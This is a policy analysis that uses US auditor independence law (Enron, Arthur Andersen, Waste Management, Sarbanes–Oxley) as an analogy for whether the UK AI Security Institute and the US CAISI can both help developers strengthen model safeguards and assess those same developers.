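# Auditor independence rules on non-audit services as an analogy for AI institutes

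## The question and the basic terms

Auditor independence rules restrict what an accounting firm may do for a company beyond checking its accounts. In the best-known restriction, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The worry was that a firm that earns money by advising a company, or has to check its own advice, might go easy on that company, and that investors would suspect this even when it didn't.

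Governments have since set up AI institutes to test and research advanced AI. Two examples are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They seem to have a similar conflict because they assess the models of developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, and also help those developers make the models harder to misuse. Can an institute credibly do both for the same company? The audit rules suggest that it cannot. How far that precedent applies depends on what an audit is, how consulting affects it, and how closely an institute's position resembles an accounting firm's.

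### What an audit is and who relies on it

A company's managers prepare its accounts, the financial statements that show what the company owns, owes and has earned. They have reasons to make the figures look good, since loans, the share price and their own pay may depend on them. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines those accounts. As the U.S. Supreme Court described the American system in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), publicly held corporations must file financial statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, and an independent certified public accountant must audit them. The auditor examines the books and records to determine whether the company followed accepted accounting principles, then issues an audit opinion, a formal statement on whether the accounts, taken as a whole, fairly present the company's position.

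An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives an unqualified opinion. If the auditor is not satisfied, or management has withheld something material, the auditor has to give a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except in some stated respect), an adverse opinion (they are not fair) or a disclaimer (the auditor cannot form a view). Each of these three alerts investors to possible trouble, and the Court thought that responsible managers would not risk a qualified opinion merely to cover up a doubtful tax position. The auditor therefore has a good deal of leverage over management, even without the power to fine or prosecute.

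The company under audit pays the auditor's fee, but the people who rely on the auditor's opinion are mostly shareholders, banks, bondholders and prospective shareholders. They cannot inspect the books and do not see the auditor's working papers. Shareholders ultimately bear the cost, because the fee comes out of their company's money, but they are scattered, and the auditor deals with management day to day. The company and the people who rely on the opinion may therefore want different opinions from the auditor.

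### Non-audit services and the two kinds of independence

Non-audit services are work other than the audit that an accounting firm does for a company it audits, such as tax planning or building the software that produces the accounts. The audit fee alone gives the firm some reason to keep its client happy. Consulting fees make the firm more dependent on the client, because it would lose more if it fell out with management. Dependence here means that an assessor needs something the assessed party can withhold. Consulting can also lead to self-review, which is assessing work that one did or helped to do. For example, if the firm's consultants built the inventory system, its auditors must decide whether to trust the inventory figures.

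Dependence and self-review often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A lucrative contract to train a client's sales staff makes the auditors dependent on the client without requiring them to review their own work. If they instead do a small, badly paid job on the inventory system, they will later have to review that work but will depend little on the fee. This distinction matters little for accounting firms, which usually charge for whatever they do, but considerably more for a government body that charges developers nothing.

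An assessor is independent in fact when its ties to the assessed party do not bias its judgement, and independent in appearance when a reasonable, informed outsider would believe that they do not. A firm that earns millions from advising a company and still issues an adverse opinion when the accounts deserve one is independent in fact, though few investors would have expected it to be. An audit partner who secretly owes money to the client's finance director may appear independent without being so in fact. The outsider must be reasonable, which excludes someone who trusts no auditor, and informed, which excludes someone who does not know about the firm's consulting work.

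*Arthur Young* helps explain why the law cares whether an auditor appears independent even when the auditor's judgement is sound, although the case was about tax papers and not consulting. The accounting firm Arthur Young & Co. audited the oil company Amerada Hess and wrote working papers while checking whether Amerada had set aside enough for taxes it might still owe. Such papers can identify a company's questionable tax positions. The Internal Revenue Service then found $7,830 of questionable payments, opened a criminal investigation and issued a summons for the papers. Amerada instructed its auditor not to comply. A federal appeals court shielded the papers, borrowing from the rule that protects a lawyer's preparatory work.

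The Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend the lawyers' rule to auditors. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, and must present the client's case in the best light. An auditor who certifies public reports has a responsibility to the public that goes beyond any employment by the client, and owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, stockholders and investors. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that this "public watchdog" function "demands that the accountant maintain total independence from the client at ...".

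The appearance of independence matters because the investors to whom the auditor owes that allegiance have to believe the auditor's opinion. The Court was confident that its ruling would not hurt the markets, because if management withheld information, the auditor would have to qualify the opinion and so warn investors. But that warning only works if investors believe the auditor. They see a short text in largely standard wording, and an unqualified opinion from a compromised firm looks the same as one from an honest firm. Outsiders can check little besides the auditor's ties to the client. If those look bad, a sensible investor discounts the opinion, however careful the audit was, and the audit fails to inform the market. The appearance of independence is still no substitute for actual independence, because investors who trust a biased auditor are worse off than those who are wary of one.

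### AISI and CAISI

The British government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in a ministerial statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. AISI's description of its work lists two activities together: testing leading systems before their public release and collaborating with top AI companies "to improve their safety and security". Part of this collaboration concerns safeguards, which are measures to prevent misuse of a model, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. In safeguard red-teaming, staff attack these measures with the developer's agreement to find weaknesses that the developer can repair. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,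 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

CAISI also dates from November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute, as Khan (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The second Trump administration announced the name CAISI in June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By November 2026 it had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. This report uses the older, shorter name for both periods. Like AISI's, the centre's mandate combines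 testing and helping. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also works on guidelines to "measure and improve" the security of AI systems and serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government. Like AISI, it has attacked developers' safeguards by agreement so that the developers could fix them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

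### The argument from analogy

The case against combining the two roles runs as follows.

1. Advisory work for a client biases, or appears to bias, the assessor of that client.
2. An institute's help with safeguards is like such advisory work in the respects that matter.
3. Outsiders rely on an institute's assessments much as they rely on audits.
4. So an institute should not both help and assess the same company, or should do so only under separation.

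Strictly speaking, premise 4 is the conclusion, but it adds the claim that the benefits of keeping the roles apart outweigh the drawbacks. Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still reject that claim, so it needs testing too. An argument from analogy can fail at any premise, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

Premise 1 is only about accounting firms, and its "or" joins two claims that need different evidence. If consulting actually biases auditors, there should be signs of it in the audits, such as errors that auditors with large consulting contracts let pass and other auditors catch. Evidence that it makes them appear biased should be found in what investors believe and do. If consulting only made auditors look biased, rules could still be justified, because an audit opinion that nobody believes is of little use, but better information for investors might be enough.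 If consulting neither biased auditors nor worried anyone, the audit ban would be a mistake, and there would be nothing to apply to AI.

Premise 2 depends heavily on what "the respects that matter" are. If the trouble with consulting was the money, the likeness is thin, because AISI is publicly funded. It receives £66 million a year by its own figures, and the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A developer might still have something other than fees to withhold, such as access to its models, but that would have to be shown separately. The likeness is much closer if the trouble was self-review, since a team that tells a developer how to repair a filter and later tests that filter is partly judging its own advice.

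Red-teaming may not count as advisory work, because its main product is a list of faults. An auditor who finds an error in draft accounts and has the company correct it before publication is doing ordinary auditing, not consulting. An institute that reports a hole in a safeguard may be doing much the same thing, but if it also helps design the patch, it is acting more like a consultant. Institutes can also give more general help. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out how the AI Security Institute aims to work with developers on best practice that might later inform formal technical standards, while "not seeking to mandate requirements". If the institute later assessed companies against those standards, it would be using criteria that the companies had helped to develop, which is a different problem from having helped one company fix a safeguard.

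The institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), weakens premise 3 more than any other text. In it, the government stated that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute therefore has no obvious counterpart to the audit opinion. Yet the reason ministers gave for having an institute is close to the reason for having auditors. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results, so ministers saw a key role for government in evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

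Outsiders do rely on AISI's findings and act on them. Late in 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a cyber-attack exercise that its staff had expected to use for several months. The model solved the exercise in 5 hours and 18 minutes. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, the Prime Minister received the findings before he declared that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences at once. But the tested version lacked the public models' barriers against cyber attacks, so the test measured what the model could do without any safeguards that AISI might have helped build. The analogy holds only if outsiders rely on the institute's assessments of safeguards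 in particular.

Premise 4 has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form bans an institute from both helping and assessing the same developer, so either the help stops or another body does the assessing. The weak form lets one institute do both if it keeps the staff who help a developer apart from the staff who assess it (internal separation) and states in its published assessments what help it gave.

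The strong form needs more support, because a ban is likely to do more harm here than in auditing. A company that may not buy consulting from its auditor can buy it from another firm, but a substitute for an AI institute is harder to find. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the work requires access to very sensitive knowledge. If that is right, the same is probably true of some of the help institutes give, such as advice on a filter meant to block instructions for biological weapons. A ban could then leave nobody to give that advice, or force the government to staff a second body from the same small pool of specialists. To justify a ban, one would want evidence of a bias that separation and disclosure cannot correct.

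Doubts about appearance alone might be enough to justify the weak form, since an assessment can easily state what help the institute gave, and readers can then decide how far to discount the result. Internal separation directly addresses self-review, because the testers no longer assess their own work. It does little about dependence, because testers on a separate team still stand to lose access if a developer can withhold its models from the whole institute.

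## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the case for a ban

Premise 1 is that advisory work biases an auditor or makes the auditor look biased. Its defenders usually point to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from the company for non-audit work than for the audit. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had argued for restrictions before Enron failed, without claiming conclusive proof that consulting compromised audits. Whether Enron supplied that proof, as it seemed to, depends on how much of Andersen's conduct the consulting explains.

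### The growth of consulting and the rule of 2000

In the 1990s consulting grew much faster than auditing. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which set out and defended the regulator's new rule in November 2000, reports that the five largest accounting firms, the "Big Five", took in more than $15 billion from management consulting and similar services in the United States in 1999. That was about half of their revenue, up from 13% in 1981. Between 1993 and 1999 consulting revenue grew by an average of 26% a year, and audit revenue by 9%.

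Most of this money came from companies the firms did not audit. Consulting for the public companies they did audit brought in about 10% of their revenue, and almost three-quarters of those companies bought no consulting from their auditor. Only 4.6% paid their auditor more for consulting than for the audit in 1999, though that was roughly three times the share in 1997. Opponents of the rule argued that the auditors' stake in their clients had therefore hardly changed. The SEC answered that the trend was steep and that some firms sold audits cheaply to win better-paid consulting. It cited *Make Audits Pay*, a guide from the accountants' professional body on turning an audit into a consulting relationship. The guide described the business adviser as "a client advocate", a role the Supreme Court had reserved for lawyers in *Arthur Young*.

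The SEC expected auditors to be biased both when their firm depended on a client's fees and when they reviewed their firm's own work. It thought a firm's concern for its reputation was a weaker safeguard against fee dependence than it appears, because the whole firm shares the damage from a bad audit while the fees go largely to one partner and one office. It also thought self-review did harm regardless of the size of the fee.

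Critics objected that nobody had shown that non-audit services affected the quality of audits. The SEC replied that the effect would be mostly on fine judgements that outsiders never see, and that demanding a failed audit for each loss of independence was like demanding a fire for each breach of the fire code. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, testified that in most of his cases nobody could tell whether money had influenced the auditor's opinion. This reasoning is a fair defence of precaution, but it is not evidence of bias, and it could justify restricting almost any relationship that looks suspicious.

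The SEC had more evidence about appearances, though it conceded that opinion was divided. In a June 2000 survey by the consultancy Brand Finance, 94% of the analysts who gave an opinion thought that large non-audit fees were likely to compromise an audit. In a poll commissioned by the accountants' professional body, however, 91% of investors considered audited accounts credible. The two results are compatible, since investors can trust audits in general and still distrust an auditor with a large consulting contract.

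Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had wanted stricter rules than the SEC adopted. The proposals drew almost 3,000 comment letters, and the restrictions on consulting were the most disputed part. Mondaq's *The SEC's New Rules on Auditor Independence* describes the outcome as a compromise between the SEC, which had first favoured banning certain services outright, and some of the largest accounting firms. The commissioners voted for it on 15 November 2000. According to Baker's *SEC Adopts Auditor Independence Rule Amendments*, the rule listed nine services as inconsistent with independence, but the SEC said existing rules already restricted seven of them. Even so, Palmrose and Saul (2001), in *The Push for Auditor Independence*, accused the SEC of trying to restructure the profession.

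The SEC accepted that banning all non-audit services would give the greatest assurance of independence, but preferred to restrict particular services. It also decided against relying on disclosure alone, reasoning that telling investors about a conflict does not remove it. Companies still had to start publishing what they paid their auditors for the audit and for other work. The rule also limited internal audit work, in which the outside auditor takes over a company's own checks on its records and controls. That limit was not due to take effect until August 2002, eight months after Enron went bankrupt.

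### Waste Management

While the SEC was writing the rule, it was also investigating Andersen's audits of Waste Management, the world's largest rubbish-hauling company. CNN Money's *SEC probing Andersen* (2000), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, said the case could become a centrepiece of the campaign against consulting. The SEC settled the case with an order, *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), which describes the auditors' decisions year by year.

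Waste Management inflated its profits mainly by pushing current expenses into later years. In the 1993 audit, Andersen's auditors calculated misstatements of $128 million, enough to reduce net income before special items by 12%. They proposed corrections, but the company refused to make them, and Andersen's senior partners approved an unqualified opinion anyway. Andersen and the company's executives then signed a list of "Action Steps", under which the company would write off the old errors over several years, typically five to seven, and change some of its methods. The company repeatedly failed to carry out the steps, and Andersen still gave it unqualified opinions for the next three years.

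In 1998 new managers admitted that the company had overstated pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion and restated the accounts, the largest restatement in the SEC's history. Andersen settled for $7 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and CNN Money's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001) reported that no Big Five firm had paid a larger civil penalty.

The fees gave Andersen a motive. Shortly after a new partner, Robert Allgyer, took charge of the audit in 1991, Waste Management capped the audit fee but let Andersen earn more from "special work". From 1991 to 1997 Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other work, and its sister firm Andersen Consulting billed about $6 million more. Of the $11.8 million, $4.5 million paid for work close to auditing, such as pension-plan audits and letters for share offerings. CNN Money, citing unnamed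 sources, put the worldwide figures at $10 million for audits and $50 million for consulting. Allgyer was also marketing director of Andersen's Chicago office, a job that included selling other services to audit clients, and the firm took its billings to Waste Management into account when it set his pay.

It is harder to show that the consulting caused the false audit reports. The SEC charged Andersen with issuing them, but did not find that the partners gave in to the company to protect consulting fees. Allgyer's largest pay rise, in 1996, was due in large part to an outside job offer and new work from a public agency in Chicago. The accounting problems also began before the fee cap. Andersen's staff had recognised the company's aggressive accounting by 1988, and about $260 million of the overstatement dated from 1991 or earlier.

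### Enron

Enron was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, together about $1 million a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). The SEC's new rule required Enron to publish these fees in the spring of 2001, months before the collapse. But the rule required only totals, so readers could not learn from them that Andersen was auditing its own work.

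Some of Andersen's work for Enron was internal auditing. Enron called the combination of Andersen's roles "an integrated audit", and most directors found it reassuring. Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the board's audit committee, maintained that Enron benefited from having Andersen involved every day and helping to design its most complex deals from the start. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea".

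Andersen also gave paid advice on the partnerships that brought Enron down. Enron used special purpose entities, separate legal bodies set up for particular deals, to keep debts and losses out of its own accounts. The accounting rules of the time let a company leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, and that money stayed at risk. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two partnerships that traded with Enron, LJM1 and LJM2, and one of his subordinates ran a third, Chewco. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen was extensively involved in deciding the accounting for virtually all of these deals. Andersen billed $5.7 million for its advice on the deals, on top of its audit fees.

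The clearest example of self-review is Andersen's work on the Raptors, four entities created with LJM2. The Raptors were supposed to compensate Enron if some of its investments lost value, but their ability to pay depended on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers and colleagues believed that sham hedges like these had raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. Andersen earned about $1.3 million for advising on the Raptors from their creation to their end, and also audited the accounts that included them. In 2001 it decided that an accounting method it had advocated for the Raptors broke the rules. The correction removed $1.2 billion from shareholders' equity, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

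The board committee had reasons to blame the auditor. Herbert Winokur, one of its three members, had chaired the finance committee of Enron's board. The committee's investigators also saw only some of Andersen's working papers. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quoted their conclusion that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional responsibilities. Andersen replied, in Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), that its audit had been rigorous, that it had made one error of judgement over a partnership, and that Enron had withheld information about another. The Senate investigators had no such stake and could subpoena documents, and they too criticised Andersen, for going along with accounting it privately distrusted.

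Andersen had classed Enron as a "maximum" risk in 1999 and 2000. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, wrote in notes for a February 1999 briefing of Enron's audit committee that Andersen was "on board" with the company's practices but that many of them "push limits". Fourteen senior Andersen partners met on 5 February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the size of his earnings from LJM and Enron's liking for deals that no specific rule covered. According to an email written the next day, they kept Enron because Andersen appeared to have the right people and processes to manage the risk.

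Later that month Andersen's head, Joseph Berardino, visited Enron's headquarters. In March, at Enron's request, the firm removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had criticised Enron's accounting internally, from his role overseeing Enron matters. Enron's ability to have a critic removed shows that it had a good deal of power over Andersen, but it is unclear from the episode whether Andersen was protecting its consulting fees, its audit fee or both.

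### Andersen's conviction and its end

Enron told Andersen's audit team on 19 October 2001 that the SEC had begun an inquiry. Over the following weeks, Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002 (Baird and Picker, *Enron*, course materials, 2002), and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. Clients had already been leaving, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Little of the firm remained by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

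The case against Arthur Andersen was about shredding documents, so neither the conviction nor its reversal shows whether consulting had biased the audits. In July 2002, weeks after the verdict, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which imposed a much broader ban on consulting for audit clients.

Andersen's collapse does support one part of the SEC's argument. The Big Five had combined US revenue of roughly $30 billion in 1999, or about $6 billion each on average, and the $52 million from Enron was less than 1% of that average. No sensible firm would risk its existence for that amount. But the account mattered far more to the partners and the office that served Enron, and they made most of the day-to-day decisions.

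### What a ban would have left in place

If Andersen had been allowed to sell Enron only audits, it would still have earned $25 million a year from the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002) compared that fee with an average of $9 million for companies in the Dow Jones industrial average, and attributed its size to the complexity and possibly the risk of the job. If so, the features of Enron's accounts that should have worried its auditors also made the audit more lucrative. A ban would have roughly halved Andersen's fees from Enron, but the firm's Houston office would still have relied heavily on one client.

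A ban on consulting also would not have stopped auditors from taking jobs with their clients. The SEC found that until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in Waste Management's history as a public company had been an Andersen auditor. About 14 former Andersen employees worked there during the 1990s. A cooling-off period, a required gap before an auditor may join a client, would have made little difference for most of them, because all but a few had left Andersen more than ten years before the 1993 audit. It might have applied to the man who became chief accounting officer in 1990, since he had come straight from running the Andersen division that audited the company.

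Weak accounting rules were a separate problem. An entity could stay off Enron's balance sheet even if the independent owner supplied only 3% of its assets, and Powers and colleagues wrote that some of the deals could legitimately have kept debt out of the accounts if Enron had met the conditions. At an audit committee meeting in 2001, Enron's corporate secretary noted that accounting rules had "not kept up" with the company's practices. Even a strict auditor with no other business at Enron might have had to accept some misleading accounts. But the accounting for Chewco and LJM1 was wrong even under these lax rules.

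A ban would have helped most with self-review. If another firm had done Enron's internal audit and helped design the Raptors, Andersen's auditors would have had none of their firm's own work to defend in those areas. AI institutes charge developers no fees, so Andersen's self-review is more useful evidence for judging them than the $27 million it earned from Enron for non-audit work.

But a ban on consulting does not eliminate self-review. A company planning an unusual deal will ask its auditor whether the proposed accounting is acceptable, and an auditor who says yes has taken a position before the audit begins. At Waste Management, Andersen negotiated the Action Steps as part of the audit, not under a consulting contract, and then had to judge accounts that fell short of that plan. The SEC explained that an auditor who has let an error pass must either keep approving the accounts or force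 a correction that reveals its earlier opinion was wrong. Any assessor who returns to the same company year after year can end up in that position.

Enron and Waste Management are also a skewed sample, because they became famous for false accounts and investigators then looked for conflicts of interest. Enron's non-audit fees were only slightly larger than its audit fee, and other Big Five clients had similar or higher ratios of non-audit to audit fees without any such scandal. Two failures cannot show whether companies that bought consulting from their auditors had worse audits than companies that did not. Answering that requires comparing many companies, as the statistical studies of audit fees attempt to do.

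## What the law forbids auditors to do for their clients

Title II of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act deals with auditor independence, and it gave the SEC until January 2003 to write the detailed rules. The resulting rules ban particular services for audit clients, although people often describe them as a ban on consulting. They let an auditor point out weaknesses in a client's systems and suggest how to fix them. Much of what AI institutes do for developers might fall under that permission, so premise 2 depends on exactly where the permission ends.

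### The tests of independence

A preliminary note to the SEC's rule of November 2000 lists four things the SEC looks at first when it judges a relationship or a service: whether it gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, makes the auditor audit its own work, makes the auditor act as the client's management or employee, or makes the auditor the client's advocate. The general standard behind these tests amounts to independence in appearance, as judged by a reasonable investor.

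The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the 2003 release that put the Act into effect, restates three of the four tests. An auditor cannot act as management, audit its own work or serve as an advocate for its client. The release omits the fourth, mutual and conflicting interests, although the SEC did not withdraw that test and used similar reasoning to explain some of the bans. The omission probably makes little practical difference. Any paid work, including the audit itself, gives an auditor some interest in common with the client, so this test alone is a poor guide to which services to ban.

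None of the three restated tests mentions money. Some commenters wanted a dollar threshold for work on a client's information systems, but the SEC did not adopt one. A firm that designed a client's accounting system for free would therefore be auditing its own work just as much as one that charged millions. Offering free help does not by itself exempt an AI institute from the comparison with auditors.

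The SEC's reasoning behind the tests was partly about money. It thought auditors who found a mistake in bookkeeping their firm did for the client might keep quiet, because the firm could lose the bookkeeping contract or be sued. Only the fear of losing the contract depends on a fee. An institute is unlikely to face such a lawsuit, but its staff could still be reluctant to admit that their own advice was bad.

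### The prohibited services

Section 201 of the Act names eight groups of services that a firm may not provide to a company while auditing it. A ninth entry lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that the Act created, prohibit other services. The table below splits two of the groups, as the SEC did in its explanations, and matches each service to the tests it fails.

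| Service | What the auditor may not do | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Keep the client's accounting records or prepare its financial statements | Own work; management |
| Financial information systems | Design, install or run a system that produces significant figures for the accounts | Own work; management |
| Valuation | Value assets or debts, or give an opinion on whether the price in a deal is fair | Own work; for opinions on price, also management |
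| Actuarial services | Calculate amounts for the accounts, such as an insurer's reserves | Own work; management |
| Internal audit | Take over the client's own checks on its accounting controls | Own work; management |
| Management functions | Serve as a director, officer or employee, make decisions, supervise, or monitor continuously | Management |
| Human resources | Search for executives, negotiate their pay or recommend a particular candidate | Mutual interest; own work |
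| Broking and investment banking | Promote the client's shares, trade for the client or control its investments | Advocacy; own work |
| Legal services | Provide a service that only a qualified lawyer may provide | Advocacy |
| Expert services | Give expert opinions that support the client in litigation or before a regulator | Advocacy |

The first five bans have an exception: a firm may provide the service if it is reasonable to conclude that the results "will not be subject to audit procedures". A firm may therefore work on software unrelated to the client's accounts, or value assets purely for tax purposes. The exception follows from the test, since a firm cannot review its own work if nobody audits that work. Under the SEC's wording, the service is banned unless the firm has grounds for thinking the exception applies. The SEC also removed older exceptions, such as one that let auditors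 keep a client's books in an emergency.

The ban on recruitment depends on the test that the SEC left off its short list. A firm that chose a client's finance director has an interest in that person's success and might be slow to report poor performance. Similarly, a firm that recommended a client's shares to its investment customers might hesitate to insist on a correction that would lower the share price. The SEC based the ban on legal services on the contrast that *Arthur Young* drew between lawyers and auditors.

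Whether an auditor may provide expert services to a client depends on who directs the work and what it is for. If directors suspect that a subsidiary has misreported its inventory, the board's audit committee may hire the auditor to inspect the records and count the goods. But the auditor may not do forensic work to help the company's lawyers defend it against an SEC investigation. If an investigation begins while the auditor is already working for the audit committee, the SEC allows the auditor to finish, provided the auditor stays in control of the work and the company's lawyers do not direct it.

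If the Act had been in force in 2000, Andersen could not have done internal audits of Enron's accounting controls. It is less clear whether the Act would have barred Andersen's advice on the partnerships. The list does not name the service Andersen sold Enron, which was advice on how to account for a new deal. A regulator could argue that Andersen was doing management's job when it helped design the Raptors, but it would have to prove that from the facts of the case.

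### Recommending and designing

Auditors must study a client's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate, so they often know better than anyone where those controls are weak. The SEC lets auditors report the weaknesses and recommend improvements, but bans them from designing or installing the controls, which it calls "fundamentally different". It reasons that designing a system means making decisions that belong to management, and that auditors who later relied on figures from the system would be checking their own work.

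Suppose a wholesaler's inventory system counts returned goods twice, once when the lorry arrives and again when staff reshelve them. The accounts then overstate inventory and therefore profit. The auditor compares the system's records with a physical count, notices the gap and traces it to the returns. This is ordinary audit work, and auditing standards require the auditor to examine the controls.

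The auditor then suggests to management and the audit committee that the system should give each return a single number and reject any second entry, which is still lawful. If management hires a software company to build a new system, the auditor may answer the company's questions about what controls to include. The SEC uses a nearly identical case, an inventory control system built by a third party, as its example of advice that does not put the auditor in the role of management. The auditor may also evaluate the controls while the software company is building them.

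The auditor may not write the specification, decide how the system will record returns and install the software, even if management asks it to. If the new system also counted some goods twice, the auditor would have to report its own firm's mistake. The law also forbids the auditor's staff to operate the system or monitor it continuously on management's behalf. Continuous monitoring is forbidden even if the auditor changes nothing in the system, because it is part of running the company.

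The SEC made similar distinctions for other services. An auditor may advise a client on actuarial methods and assumptions but may not produce the valuation. The auditor's valuation specialists may check figures that the client or an outside expert prepared, because those figures are not the auditor's own.

The lawful version of the inventory example still involves some self-review. In the next year's audit, the auditor tests a system that includes a suggestion the auditor made about numbering returns, and would be a little embarrassed to find that it had failed. The SEC accepts this because better controls give investors better accounts and make a good audit easier. Management also decides what to do with the advice, so the auditor has less of a stake in the result than if it had built the system itself.

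How well that separation works depends on whether management understands the advice. If management copies a ten-page recommendation without understanding it, the auditor has in effect designed the system, whatever the documents call its role. The line between advising and designing is clearest when the client has the expertise to reject advice, and it blurs when the auditor knows much more than the client.

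For AI institutes, the closest equivalent of a control is a safeguard. If the same rule applied, an institute could attack a developer's safeguard, report flaws, suggest repairs and later retest it, as long as the developer chose and made the changes. The institute could not write a safeguard for the developer and then assess it. Audit law therefore gives less support to a ban on combining help and assessment than the usual summary of that law suggests. Anyone who uses premise 2 to justify such a ban has to show that institutes do more than find faults and recommend repairs, or that their recommendations leave developers with little to decide.

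### Approval, tax work and disclosure

An auditor may sell a client any service that the Act and the SEC's rules do not prohibit, if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand. The rules do not limit what a firm sells to companies it does not audit. Before the Act, management usually hired the auditor, negotiated the fee and bought the other services. Sections 201 and 202 move the decision on other services from the managers whose accounts are being audited to the committee. According to the SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003), the committee can adopt a general policy instead of voting on each contract, but the policy has to be detailed about the particular service.

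There is an exception for services that nobody recognised as non-audit work when the engagement began. They must come to no more than 5% of what the client pays the auditor that year, and the committee must still approve them before the audit ends.

Approval by an audit committee protects investors only if the committee is sceptical. Enron's audit committee, whose former chairman defended Andersen's many roles, would probably have approved any advisory work the law left to its discretion.

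Tax work is the largest exception to the logic of the tests. An auditor who plans a client's taxes may later have to judge whether the accounts set aside enough to pay them, which looks much like self-review. When the SEC proposed its rules, it suggested that audit committees consider the three tests in deciding on tax services. Some commenters objected that this would overturn a long-standing policy, others wanted to ban tax work, and still others argued that tax work improved audits. The SEC decided to keep allowing it, pointing out that accounting firms had always done tax work for audit clients and that the Internal Revenue Service could examine any tax return.

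Even so, an auditor may not represent a client in a tax court, because that is advocacy. The SEC also told audit committees to scrutinize any deal the auditor had proposed if its only business purpose might be to avoid tax and the law might not support its tax treatment. The treatment of tax work shows that the Act's list of banned services is partly a compromise between the tests and what firms were already doing.

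Companies must also publish what they pay the auditor under four headings: audit, audit-related, tax and other services. Readers of Enron's disclosures had seen much broader totals. The SEC also requires companies to publish their approval policies and the share of fees that fell under the 5% exception, so investors can judge how strict the committee has been.

### Rotation, pay and moves to the client

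Some rules apply to individuals, whatever services the firm sells. Section 203 requires the partner who leads an audit and the second partner who reviews it to leave the engagement after five years. The SEC added that they must stay off it for another five years. Until then, the profession had required only the lead partner to rotate, after seven years and with a two-year break.

Other partners with an important role in the audit must rotate after seven years and stay away for two. The SEC had first proposed a five-year limit and a five-year break for almost every partner on an audit. One commenter calculated that this would mean replacing 181 partners in 88 countries for a single multinational client, and the SEC narrowed the rule. It wanted someone to take a fresh look at the accounts without the audit losing everyone who understood them. The rule applies to partners, not firms, so the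 same firm can audit a company indefinitely. Congress ordered a study of mandatory firm rotation instead of requiring it.

Under SEC rules, a firm also loses its independence if an audit partner is paid for selling the client anything other than audit, review and similar work. This rule would have affected Robert Allgyer, Andersen's partner on the Waste Management audit. Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the audit committee which accounting policies are critical. The auditor must also report the alternative treatments it has discussed with management and which one the auditor prefers, so the directors should hear about it if management rejects that treatment.

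Section 206 sets a one-year cooling-off period for auditors who join a client. It disqualifies the accounting firm from the audit, rather than barring the auditor from the job, if the client's chief executive, chief financial officer or another senior financial manager worked on that audit for the firm within the year before the current audit began. The SEC extended the rule to anyone who oversees the company's financial reporting, including directors. The rule covers the lead and reviewing partners however little time they spent on the audit, and other team members if they worked on it for more than ten hours.

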